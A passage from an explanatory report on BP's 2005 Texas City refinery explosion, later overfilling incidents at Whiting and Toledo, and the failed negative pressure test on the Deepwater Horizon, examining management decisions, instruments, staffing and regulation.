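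For two years, BP had held such reviews for startups after maintenance shutdowns, but the written policy was still a draft marked "For Comment," and the safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know that it applied to this startup. The missed review therefore looks more like ignorance of a new requirement than a habit of skipping it. The false initials fit a wider pattern, since the board found that staff throughout the refinery signed off on safety requirements they had not met.

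### Why nothing shut off the feed automatically

Even if every instrument had worked, an operator would still have had to notice the problem and act in time, because the tower had no interlock, a device that automatically cuts off the feed or heat when the level gets too high. In 1985, an Instrument Society of America publication had suggested controls that would reduce and eventually stop the feed to a column as the level rose.

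A 1993 hazard study at the refinery named the tower's level instruments as the protection against overfilling. A separate review of the relief system cited the level transmitter and its alarm as reasons to conclude that overfilling was not a credible event. Yet neither review led the refinery to put these instruments on its list of critical equipment, and investigators found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident.

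An interlock would have needed its own sensor, because one that relied on the faulty transmitter and was set to trip at 100 percent would not have stopped the feed that morning. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower would have shown the rising level much more reliably, because it responds to the weight of all the liquid above it. At a specific gravity of 0.6, 6.5 feet of liquid adds less than 2 psi at the bottom, while 158 feet adds about 41 psi. An error in the density would change that figure by perhaps a tenth, far too little to hide the difference.

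An interlock set near the procedure's 50 percent level would also have tripped in most of the earlier startups. BP would then have had to change how operators started the tower, or operators would have had to bypass the interlock.

### Did the lessons last?

BP overfilled another tower within nine months. On December 13, 2005, during a startup at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, a newly installed level transmitter failed while a tower's outlet was closed. Liquid overflowed into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. Two pressure gauges that could have revealed the high level were not working.

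The worst later case occurred on September 20, 2022, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which BP operated. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces it to disruption that followed a leak and the shutdown of several units that morning. At 5:41 p.m. a control room operator opened a valve that sent naphtha, a light flammable liquid, to a tower that was handling only vapor. The tower filled and overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. Control room staff told outside operators to drain the drum as fast as they could. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released naphtha onto the ground. It formed a vapor cloud that ignited at 6:46 p.m., and both men died.

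This time the control room had far too many alarms. Industry guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which is too many for one operator to handle. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the main control console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds. It recorded 281 in the worst ten minutes of the evening. One operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in."

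The useful alarms were mixed in with many others. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but nobody in the control room radioed the outside operators about it until 6:17. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. An operator had also temporarily hidden two high-level alarms for the overflowing tower, which was a standard way to clear repeated alarms from the screen. The most frequent alarm from 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. was for high flow into the drum from the part of the refinery supplying the naphtha. It went off 22 times in one minute. Investigators found no sign that anyone acted on it, and the naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04.

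BP monitored its alarms mostly through monthly averages. From January to March 2022, the console averaged between five and eight alarms an hour, and its record met industry targets in most months that year. On the day of the fire, it averaged 254 an hour. The main industry standard set targets only for periods of at least 30 days, so the average for an otherwise good month could hide one disastrous shift.

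The level instruments had only partly improved. The fuel gas drum had a radar gauge, whose reading does not depend on the liquid's density, and a second gauge whose reading does. BP had calibrated the second gauge for a water-based solution instead of naphtha, and it stuck at about 67 percent while the drum overflowed, much as the Texas City transmitter had read 78 percent. Naphtha had already reached the same drum by the same route in 2019, when one gauge showed 100 percent and the other stayed at about 65 percent. BP's investigators recommended ways to prevent a blockage elsewhere in the plant but did nothing lasting about the overflow or the conflicting gauges.

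After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the refinery install control screens showing the balance of flows and automatic controls to prevent overfilling. At its Toledo refinery, BP had no display designed to show a flow imbalance for either the tower or the drum. It had identified a control that would close the naphtha valve when the tower's level rose too high, but had not installed it. The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, now analyzes alarm floods every day and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The board has closed its recommendation on alarm floods.

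## Which dangers at Texas City had management accepted?

The tower could have overflowed without killing anyone. Fifteen people died because the liquid went to a drum with an open stack and contractors were working in trailers nearby. Managers and engineers, first at Amoco and then at BP, had decided to keep the drum and put the trailers there. They also decided how many operators ran the unit and how many days in a row those operators worked. Many of these decisions were written down, unlike the operators' habit of overfilling the tower.

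### The blowdown drum

In 1977 Amoco's Process Safety Standard No. 6 banned new blowdown stacks that vented to the air, and BP kept the standard after the merger. Refineries had to convert existing stacks to a flare or another closed system when they outgrew the stacks or made major modifications. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified three occasions when the splitter's drum should have been converted. In 1985 Amoco converted the tower for use as the splitter, and in 1997 it replaced the 40-year-old drum and stack with similar equipment. By 2003 corrosion had disabled the drum's system for cooling hot vapor. Inspectors that year found that most of the trays inside had collapsed. They stopped the inspection because the remaining trays could have fallen on them, and BP closed the drum back up without repairing it.

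BP managers later said the 1997 work was a "replacement in kind" and so did not trigger the standard. The standard had no such exemption, and the board found no record that anyone had relied on one.

Amoco had other chances to remove the open stacks. Its planners proposed doing so in 1991 but left the work out of their ten-year plan because they did not expect regulators to require it. In 1992 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited Amoco over a similar drum elsewhere in the refinery and suggested a flare. Amoco replied that the drum met the industry's guide to relief systems, and OSHA withdrew the citation in 1994. The 1997 edition of that guide did not include overfilling a vessel among its 16 causes of excess pressure. In 1993 Amoco considered replacing all the stacks as part of a larger project but dropped the idea because the project would have cost $400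 million.

The cheapest opportunity to connect the drum to a flare came in early 2002, when BP was building a flare for the unit next door. The design engineers asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve the splitter's unit as well. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, though that was only the cost of the extra width, and connecting the drum would have cost more. The refinery manager told them to build only what had been approved and to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases."

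Later that year another BP team considered a flare while working to reduce benzene emissions. The team needed a current study of the unit's relief valves and the pipes leading from them, but budget cuts had delayed the study until the end of 2004. The team chose a cheaper system that left the relief valves venting to the drum. As the estimated cost of the refinery-wide project rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed its aim to meeting the legal limit on benzene waste and canceled even the cheaper system. The study should have been finished by 1993. In 1994 an engineer mistakenly closed the action item for it, believing that a contractor had checked every pipe into the drum, but the contractor had left out the splitter's. A later deadline for reviewing the valves was March 31, 2005, eight days after the explosion.

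Meanwhile the drum kept releasing flammable material. The board documented eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Six produced vapor clouds at or near ground level that could have exploded, and the other two were stack fires. One fire, in July 2000, burned through five 12-hour shifts, and nobody investigated it. The board's report gives different figures for how many of the eight incidents the companies investigated: none, two or three. "None" must be wrong, since Amoco investigated the February 1994 incident, in which the tower was overfilled. BP's databases had no record of three of the incidents and listed the other five as environmental releases.

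The closest precedent occurred at another unit in August 2004. Relief valves sent liquid to that unit's blowdown drum, the drum's high-level alarm failed, and liquid came out of the stack. A gas detector sounded, and the crew sprayed water to disperse the vapor before it could ignite.

According to the board, a properly designed flare system would have prevented a hazardous release, but that depends on the size of the flare's own drum. At Milford Haven in 1994, liquid from an overfilled tower reached a flare system, and a pipe leading from its drum broke. Engineers following the industry guide at Texas City might not have allowed for an overfilled tower either. A flare would very likely have made the release smaller but might not have prevented it.

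### The trailers

BP put the trailers beside the unit because contractors were overhauling another unit across the road. The spot had been in use for years, and in 2002 BP installed utility connections there for trailers. In 2004 the refinery had 122 trailers, with room for about 800 people.

Every new trailer required a management of change review. Reviewers had to state whether the trailer would stand within 350 feet of a process unit. If so, they had to analyze the location using an Amoco workbook, but the rule did not forbid putting the trailer there. In September 2004 the refinery's process safety manager received an email about weaknesses in the workbook, including how it treated explosions and crowded trailers used for short periods. Texas City dismissed the concern, arguing that its checklist called for 350 feet and that the risk of death at that distance was very low.

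That same month, BP reviewed a plan to put a double-wide trailer at the site. The reviewers correctly answered that it would be within 350 feet, but none had been trained to use the workbook, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead of the analysis. Contractors moved in that November, although two safety items were still open and the unit's superintendent had never approved the change. In January and February 2005, BP added nine more trailers without any review. Twelve of the 15 deaths were at the double-wide.

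A proper analysis might still have approved the site. The industry standard behind the workbook normally measured occupancy as an annual average, which understated how many people were in temporary offices while they were in use. If 20 people work 40 hours a week in a trailer for three months, the occupancy during that time is 800 person-hours a week, but the annual average is only 200, the bottom of the standard's suggested range for deciding which buildings to study. The standard also relied mostly on damage to conventional buildings from earthquakes, bombs and storms. Both it and the workbook underestimated how badly the blast would hurt people in trailers. The explosion injured people in trailers as far as 480 feet from the drum, so a fixed limit of 350 feet would have saved lives but not prevented every injury.

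BP also enforced its parking rules poorly. A map posted in the trailers showed that parking was banned along the road beside the unit, but many contractors parked there anyway. One of their pickups probably ignited the vapor.

### Staffing, fatigue and training

The refinery's fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, fell 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. In 1999 BP's chief executive called for cash costs to be cut at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 percent in the first year. The head of one BP refinery thought the target was unsafe and refused to meet it in full.

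As part of these savings, BP merged two control room jobs into one, and in 2001 it added a third unit to the same desk. BP estimated that running the three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. A 2001 review recommended a second control room operator during any planned startup, but BP supplied one only for certain steps. A supervisor raised the problem again in November 2004. On March 23, the day supervisor who knew the unit left in mid-morning for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it replaced him. Two technicians who could have helped were working on another unit.

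The control room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days. He usually slept five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than on his normal schedule. The board multiplied the shortfall by the number of days to estimate his lost sleep:

1.5 hours × 29 days = 43.5 hours.

The night lead operator had worked 33 days in a row and the day lead operator 37. BP had no policy limiting such schedules, and the union contract set minimum hours but no maximum.

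The board concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident. It noted that the operators kept trying to relieve the high pressure without asking what was causing it, a narrowing of attention typical of tired people. But the false level reading and poor training could have led a rested crew to do the same, and there is not enough evidence to separate these causes.

From 1998 to 2004, BP also halved the training budget for its Texas City area sites, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut the training staff from 28 to 8. Since 2000, the training department had asked for simulators that would have let operators practice startups and emergencies. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that cost had been the main objection to them.

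The clearest record of managers knowingly accepting more risk to save money is from July 2004, when the refinery's managers proposed to BP's head of refining and marketing that they rely "wherever possible" on people and procedures rather than new equipment. They wrote that this would save capital but leave staff working within a "shrinking margin for human error," so the refinery would have to invest in its workforce.

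### The warnings that reached managers

Managers had plenty of warning about the refinery's condition, much of it from studies they had ordered themselves.

| Warning | What it said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Study ordered by the site's new director, August 2002 | More than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001; "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | Managers proposed a five-year, $150 million program, mainly for pipes, docks, tanks and utilities. Nobody carried out the recommended study of the process units. |
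| Follow-up study, October 2002 | Poor equipment condition was "clearly linked" to a decade of lower maintenance spending | That month BP's refining chief declared a financial "crisis mode," and a manager at the refinery ruled out new training courses. |
| Safety audit, September 2003 | Equipment in poor condition, training deficient, safety actions overdue | BP introduced a compliance program aimed largely at workers' behavior. |
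| Investigation of a $30 million furnace fire, March 2004 | Staff felt pressure to meet schedules and budgets, and put off repairs | Supervisors postponed repairs again before the March 2005 startup. |
| Presentation by the process safety manager, August 2004 | Texas City accounted for over 90 percent of BP refining's losses from process accidents that year | In early 2005 managers made finishing process safety work one of the site's goals. |
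| "Safety Reality" presentation to supervisors, November 2004 | 23 workers had died at the site in 30 years; "Texas City is not a safe place to work" | The action items emphasized following work rules. |

The most thorough warning came in January 2005 from the Telos Group, a consulting firm that the refinery's leader had hired to assess its safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents," and learned that workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. They traced this partly to managers' incentives. Injuries and overspent budgets counted against the manager in charge at the time, but neglected equipment might not fail until someone else had the job. The refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997.

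The refinery's leader accepted the findings. On March 17, he summarized them for his supervisors and said that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever." Two days earlier, the refinery's safety plan had warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

Most of these warnings concerned the refinery as a whole, so they would not have led a manager straight to the raffinate splitter. A 2004 audit came closer by noting that the calculations for many relief valves had been missing for about ten years. Completing them could have revealed that the blowdown drum was too small.

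### How good injury figures hid the danger

A refinery can be getting better at preventing falls and vehicle accidents while becoming more likely to explode. Engineers call the first concern personal safety and the second process safety. BP judged Texas City mainly by its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers:

injury rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

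The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year. A site with 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year therefore has a rate of 1. If the yearly chance of a major explosion doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent, the site will probably still report a rate of about 1 the following year, because an explosion remains unlikely. Managers who look only at that rate cannot see that the danger has doubled.

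Before the accident, Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers reported their "best ever" rate to a visiting executive. But between 2002 and 2004, the number of incidents in which material escaped from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP recorded these incidents but did not use the figures to manage the refinery.

Bonuses strengthened the bias. Cost targets determined half of the site's bonus and safety determined a tenth, and for 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. In 2003 BP stopped counting completed process safety tasks toward the bonus. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the process safety manager blamed the change in the bonus formula. BP raised the site's bonuses even though three workers had died in 2004. Its vice president for refining safety told the U.S. Chemical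 Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had held back because the injury figures were improving.

The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), identified the same error, saying in a passage that Izundu quoted in Oil & Gas Journal that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. It also warned that a long period without an accident can breed complacency, until "people can forget to be afraid." That warning describes the executives who took comfort from the injury rate better than it describes the workers at Texas City, many of whom were afraid.

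OSHA also relied on injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, the agency promised to take the risk of rare disasters into account. But from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at refineries.

### Did spending cuts cause the accident?

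When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board released its final report in 2007, someone asked its chair, Carolyn Merritt, whether the conclusions came down to continued cost-cutting despite repeated warnings. "I think that summarizes it extremely well," she replied (EHS Today, *CSB*). BP expressed "strong disagreement" with many of the findings (EHS Today, *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report*), but its statement did not explain why (Dittrick 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

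BP admitted safety lapses and set aside $1.6 billion for claims, according to the NZ Herald. It paid OSHA a $21 million fine and promised to remove from its American refineries every open blowdown system handling flammable material. The Independent reported that BP would adopt all the Baker Panel's recommendations and accept an independent monitor for five years.

The evidence for a link to spending is strongest for the blowdown drum. Cost appears in the records of several decisions to keep it, and budget cuts delayed the study that might have exposed its weakness. The evidence is also good for training and control room staffing. It is weaker for the instruments, because the most immediate reason for postponing repairs was the startup schedule, and an up-to-date data sheet would have cost almost nothing. Convenience explains the placement of the trailers better than cost does, and moving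 them would have been cheap.

Amoco turned down the first proposals to replace the stacks years before BP took over, so BP's cuts of 1999 cannot explain those decisions. In late 2004, after a year of fatal accidents, BP's refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005, and the refinery's leader won back less than half of it. This cut probably came too late to have much effect on equipment by March 2005.

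In BP's favor, total maintenance spending at Texas City rose 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, and the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. But much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and years of neglect would also have raised that spending. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, so BP could have afforded a flare, a second operator and a simulator.

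### New standards for trailers, indicators and fatigue

At Texas City, placing a trailer closer to a hazard had only required more paperwork. After the accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, to help close the gaps it had exposed. In 2007 the institute published Recommended Practice 753, which keeps ordinary wooden trailers out of the areas closest to explosion hazards and calls for companies to move people away from those areas if their work does not require them to be there.

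Recommended Practice 754, published in 2010, gave companies a common way to count process safety failures, from large releases down to smaller signs of trouble such as an opened relief valve or an overdue inspection. Under such a system, BP should have counted the two earlier startups that probably opened the splitter's relief valves.

Recommended Practice 755, also from 2010, allows no more than 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts during maintenance shutdowns. Under that limit, the control room operator would have had time off in early March. These are industry standards rather than federal regulations, and a company can adopt them without changing its habits. After a later round of OSHA citations at Texas City, the safety board's next chairman, Bresland, said in *CSB Statement Following OSHA BP Citations* that the alleged violations strongly suggested BP had "yet to achieve an effective safety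 culture" for preventing such accidents.

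## How was a failed pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon accepted as a success?

The drill pipe gauge on the Deepwater Horizon was accurate, unlike the level reading that hid the danger at Texas City. For about three hours, the gauge showed that the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well had failed. BP's supervisors and the Transocean crew discussed the readings at length, then accepted an explanation that made them seem harmless. They had no written criteria for passing or failing the test, no formal training in it from Transocean, and no duty to check the result with anyone on shore.

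### What the test measures

Take a simplified well 18,000 feet deep, with oil at 12,000 psi in the rock at the bottom. If mud weighing 14 pounds per gallon fills the well, then at 0.052 psi per foot for each pound per gallon it presses on the bottom with

0.052 × 14 × 18,000 ≈ 13,100 psi,

which is enough to hold the oil back even without cement. Replacing the upper part of the mud with seawater, as BP planned at Macondo, takes away about 2,350 psi and leaves 10,750. The oil now pushes inward with 1,250 psi more than the fluid pushes outward, and only the cement keeps it out.

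To test the cement, the crew opens a valve at the top of the well and lets fluid out until the gauge reads zero, which drillers call bleeding off the pressure. They then close the valve and wait. If the cement holds, the well is sealed and the gauge stays at zero. Very little fluid comes out of a sealed well during the bleeding, because liquids hardly compress. If the cement leaks, oil pushes in and the gauge in this example climbs toward 1,250 psi, or, if the crew leaves the valve open, fluid keeps flowing out.

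The crew can measure the pressure through the drill pipe, which hangs inside the well, or through the kill line, a narrow pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer on the seafloor. If both pipes contain the same fluid and open into the same space, their pressures must match. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling compared them to two straws in one glass of water.

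The well had passed two other kinds of test earlier that day. The crew tested the seal at the top of the casing, then raised the pressure inside the casing to 2,700 psi for half an hour to check for leaks. Neither test reached the cement at the bottom because a plug above it blocked the pressure, so only the negative pressure test could check that cement.

### The readings on April 20

Preparations began at about 3 p.m. The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the top part of the well. They separated the two with a spacer, a fluid that keeps seawater from contaminating the mud. They planned to push all the spacer above the blowout preventer and then close one of its rubber rings, the annular preventer. Closing the ring would stop the heavy fluid in the riser from pressing on the well.

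| Time | What the crew did | What they saw | What they should have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the annular preventer | 2,325 psi on the drill pipe | About 1,610 psi |
| 4:55 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe to 1,250 psi to match the kill line, then opened the kill line to the well | 1,400 psi on the drill pipe, 645 on the kill line | The same pressure on both |
| 4:58 p.m. | Tried to bleed the drill pipe to zero, then closed it | A fall to 260 psi, then a rise to 1,262 | Zero, staying at zero |
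| 5:26 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe to zero and closed it | A rise to 773 psi | Zero, staying at zero |
| 5:53 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe to zero through the kill line | A rise to 1,400 psi over the next 30 to 40 minutes | Zero, staying at zero |
| 7:15 to 7:45 p.m. | Watched the kill line after bleeding it to zero | Zero on the kill line, 1,400 psi on the drill pipe | Zero on both |

The amount of fluid that came out was as clear a sign of trouble as the pressures. Witnesses disagree about how much the crew bled off just before 5 p.m., but several put it at 23 to 25 barrels. That morning the crew had needed about 6.5 barrels to raise the pressure in the well from zero to 2,500 psi. At that rate, lowering it by 1,000 psi should have released less than three barrels.

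At about 5:10 the crew noticed that the fluid level in the riser was dropping. Heavy fluid was leaking down past the annular preventer into the well. This could have raised the pressure there, so at first there was a harmless explanation for the readings. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's manager on the rig, told the crew to tighten the preventer. They topped up the riser and the level held steady, so a leak from above could no longer account for the readings.

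When the crew bled the drill pipe again, about 15 barrels came out, though a calculation would have predicted three to five. The pressure then rose to 773 psi and would probably have gone higher if the crew had not started bleeding it off again. Because the riser leak had been fixed, the extra fluid had to be coming from the rock.

The room was busy. The night crew had begun to arrive for the 6 p.m. shift change, and a group of BP and Transocean executives was touring the rig. One of the executives, Daun Winslow of Transocean, saw that the drilling team was confused and asked Harrell and a senior colleague to stay behind and help.

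BP had two supervisors on the rig, known as well site leaders. Bob Kaluza had the day shift and Don Vidrine was about to replace him. Shortly before 6 p.m. Kaluza had the crew bleed the well through the kill line, reportedly saying, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens." The drill pipe pressure fell almost to zero, which suggests the two pipes were still connected. Water spurted from the kill line until the crew shut it. The drill pipe pressure then climbed to 1,400 psi, about what later analysis predicted for a well with no cement at the bottom. John Smith, an independent drilling expert, called this a "conclusive failure" of the test.

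This reading worried the supervisors. Vidrine asked for another test, this time on the kill line, because BP's latest permit had specified it. The crew filled the line, bled off less than a barrel and watched it for half an hour. Nothing flowed and the pressure stayed at zero, so the group counted the test as passed. The other gauge still read 1,400 psi, and the permit gave them no reason to ignore it.

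They could have resolved the contradiction by opening the drill pipe once more. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concludes that bleeding the pipe at the end of the test would probably have revealed the connection to the reservoir.

### The "bladder effect"

According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher who supervised the drilling crew on the night shift, gave a reassuring explanation for the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. He said it was to be expected because heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the closed rubber ring, which passed the pressure on to the fluid below, like a hand on a full water bladder. "Bob and Don, this happens all the time," he reportedly told the supervisors. The driller, Dewey Revette, apparently said he had seen it before too.

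Every industry expert Bartlit's team consulted said no such effect exists. If the ring did squeeze the fluid below it, letting a little fluid out would relieve the pressure. The pressure could return from zero to 1,400 psi only if something entered the well, and the riser was no longer losing fluid. Under Anderson's theory, the squeeze should also have raised the pressure in the kill line, which opened into the well below the same ring, but the kill line gauge read zero while the other read 1,400.

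The theory may have seemed plausible partly because the numbers happened to fit. The riser was about 5,000 feet long, and a column of mud that high outweighs a column of seawater by

0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 5,000 ≈ 1,400 psi.

There is no evidence that anyone on the rig worked this out, but an experienced driller might have recognized the figure as roughly the pressure that the riser's weight could put on the well if the ring leaked. Murry Sepulvado, a BP well site leader who was ashore that day, told investigators that such leaks were common. If Anderson did see similar pressures on other wells, leaking rings may have caused them.

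The supervisors did not accept the bladder effect at once. Vidrine kept bringing up the 1,400 psi for so long that, by his account, the crew found it "humorous." Kaluza reasoned that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee in the room, asked about the effect and accepted the explanation, though he later agreed that it made no sense. A week after the blowout, Kaluza still described the test results as "rock solid," and he wrote to BP's managers suggesting that their investigation consider the bladder effect.

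All of this comes from BP's side. Anderson and Revette died on the rig, and neither Kaluza nor Vidrine would speak to Bartlit's team, which relied on notes by BP's investigators. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* says that at least two investigators attended each interview, but that they did not record the interviews or ask witnesses to check the notes. BP stood to benefit from attributing the idea to Transocean's men, and Transocean disputes the accounts.

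Still, the three BP accounts agree, Lambert gave his in public testimony, and Bartlit's team found no testimony or documents that contradicted them. Kaluza's message to his managers is especially good evidence that he believed the theory, because it reflected badly on him. The evidence about who proposed the theory, and how they worded it, is weaker.

Industry practice gave the final decision to BP's well site leader, but Bartlit's team concluded that the men had decided as a group, with the experienced Transocean crew arguing that the test was good and the supervisors eventually agreeing. Their wish for consensus probably blurred who was responsible. The team also thought that the men had assumed from the start that the cement was sound, and kept testing and offering explanations until the results seemed to confirm it.

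### The spacer and the blocked kill line

If oil and gas were pushing into the well, the kill line should have shown pressure. The best-supported explanation for its zero reading is that spacer had blocked the line.

The spacer was an odd mixture of leftovers from two batches of thick material, which BP had ordered earlier that month to plug cracked rock where the well was losing mud. BP would have had to dispose of the leftovers as hazardous waste if it shipped them ashore. BP and its mud contractor, M-I SWACO, reasoned that once the material had passed through the well, the law would treat it as drilling fluid and they could dump it in the sea, so they used it as spacer.

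Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a mixture for this purpose. Sepulvado had heard that BP's onshore staff tested it within hours of the suggestion, but BP's investigators could find no record of a test. M-I SWACO had warned that the material might set in narrow openings. The volume was also unusually large because the aim was to get rid of all of the material. Bartlit's team put it at 454 barrels, when about 200 would normally be enough, while BP's investigators counted 424 barrels of spacer and 30 of fresh water.

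The mixture was also very heavy, at 16 pounds per gallon against 8.6 for seawater. Each foot of spacer standing where seawater should have been adds

0.052 × (16 − 8.6) ≈ 0.385 psi.

The pressure readings can therefore be used to estimate how much spacer the crew had left below the blowout preventer. At 4:53 the drill pipe pressure was 715 psi too high, which corresponds to about 1,860 feet of spacer. Two minutes later the drill pipe and the kill line differed by 755 psi, which corresponds to about 1,960 feet. Smith estimated that spacer extended at least 1,830 feet below the seafloor. Transocean believed that about 100 barrels remained below the blowout preventer. BP's investigators calculated that the spacer had cleared the blowout preventer by 12 feet, but they assumed that none of it had sunk through the lighter seawater beneath.

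More spacer leaked down past the annular preventer. If spacer eventually filled the 3,300 feet between the seafloor and the end of the drill pipe, its extra weight would have offset about 1,270 of the 1,400 psi, leaving only 130 psi to push water up the kill line. Smith estimated that the spacer needed to absorb just 100 to 200 psi to stop the flow, which is plausible for crack-plugging material in a pipe about three inches wide. The kill line seems to have been clear just before 6 p.m., so the spacer may have moved into it during the bleeding.

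Investigators considered other causes, but each has a weakness. BP suggested that someone had left a valve closed, though the crew had been using the same line shortly before. Transocean suspected leftover mud in the line, but Smith found that the pumped volumes and pressures indicated a line full of seawater. Two BP engineers proposed ice-like crystals of gas and water, but had no evidence that gas had reached the blowout preventer that early.

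The spacer would have weakened the test even if it had blocked nothing. The test was meant to show whether the cement could hold with only seawater in the upper part of the well. Heavy spacer there pressed down on the oil and gas and took some of the load off the cement. The crew could have opened the annular preventer, pumped in more seawater to push the spacer up and out, and restarted the test. John Guide, the BP manager in Houston who supervised the well site leaders, later said he would have expected them to do so once they knew the ring had leaked.

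### What the crew did not have

Nobody had told the crew what result to look for. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and practice varied from rig to rig. The crew of another Transocean rig, the Marianas, had tested the same well months earlier, using light oil instead of seawater and the kill line instead of the drill pipe. On April 20 both Kaluza and Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, asked an M-I SWACO engineer how the Deepwater Horizon's crew usually ran the test. One Transocean witness recalled a laminated procedure in the drilling cabin, but the BP supervisor he named as its author did not remember it. The procedure would have contained no figures for this well.

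BP's instructions for the test lacked detail. Morel's draft plan of April 12 left the test out until a well site leader told him to add it, and Kaluza later left it out of a briefing until Harrell corrected him. M-I SWACO's final written procedure said only to "conduct negative test." Its author, the mud engineer Leo Lindner, did specify how much spacer and seawater to pump, so his instructions were the most detailed anyone had. But the seawater volume may have been too small to clear the spacer, and he gave no expected pressures or return volumes.

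The plans also had no pass or fail criteria. Kaluza later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Kaluza, Vidrine and Morel all described success in terms of whether fluid flowed. By that standard, the test passed if nothing flowed from the kill line, whatever the pressure on the drill pipe. Other BP well site leaders routinely calculated the expected pressures and volumes before starting. The calculations were simple, but nobody seems to have done them on April 20.

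Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret the test, and its well control handbook did not describe it. Crew members learned on the job. The company argued that they were tradesmen, not engineers, and could not be expected to make sense of such complicated results. Bartlit's team found this inconsistent because Transocean expected its crews to recognize kicks while drilling, in harder conditions. In a negative pressure test, the crew also watches for a kick, after deliberately making the well light enough to leak.

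Kaluza missed some of the early signs because he was in his office working on the next stage of the job. He was probably absent when the drill pipe read 2,325 psi and when the pressure readings from the two pipes first differed. His latest performance review had criticized him for spending too little time on the rig floor.

As far as investigators could tell, nobody on the rig asked for help from shore. One crew member testified that Kaluza had called Guide after the first test, but Guide denied it and the telephone records are inconclusive. Neither company required its staff to report the result. Both expected a call if the men were unsure, and BP's supervisors had called only the day before about a problem with equipment at the bottom of the casing. Morel said that under BP's decision tree the men were supposed to contact Guide if the test was unsuccessful, but they had no reason to do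 so if they believed it had succeeded.

The best remaining chance for an outside opinion came shortly before 9 p.m., when BP engineer Mark Hafle called from Houston to ask how the work was going. Vidrine told him there had been problems with the test but the crew had resolved them. According to BP's interview notes, Vidrine may have called the test "squirrelly" and mentioned the 1,400 psi. Hafle had the well data on his screen and could have looked up the earlier readings. Some accounts say Hafle heard about the pressure and suggested checking which valves were open, while others say Vidrine never mentioned it. By then the crew had been replacing mud with seawater for nearly an hour, and the well was about to start flowing.

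The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, did not require the test. Morel had searched the regulations and asked colleagues whether he had missed something. The industry had no standard for the test either, and one independent expert told investigators that he had to consult an academic text to find a procedure.

### What US rules require now

In October 2010 the federal government began to require a negative pressure test on all offshore wells. Companies had to submit their procedures and criteria for success in advance, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). In August 2012 regulators narrowed the requirement to wells with a blowout preventer on the seafloor or with casing hung from the seafloor, according to the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012). Macondo would still have needed the test.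 Many other wells don't need it because enough heavy fluid stays in them after the rig leaves to hold back the oil.

A 2016 rule consolidated the requirements for well control and added others, including some on real-time well monitoring, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. In February 2026 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement proposed further changes to how companies investigate blowout preventer failures and document the qualifications of outside reviewers. Neither of the two sections listed for revision in BSEE (2026) covers the negative pressure test.

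*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported in July that the Interior Department had combined its two offshore bureaus. Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses reforms made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. By August the department was proposing drilling rules through a body called the Marine Minerals Administration, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*.

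The current text on the test, as of July 10, 2026, appears in the eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It addresses several of the gaps at Macondo:

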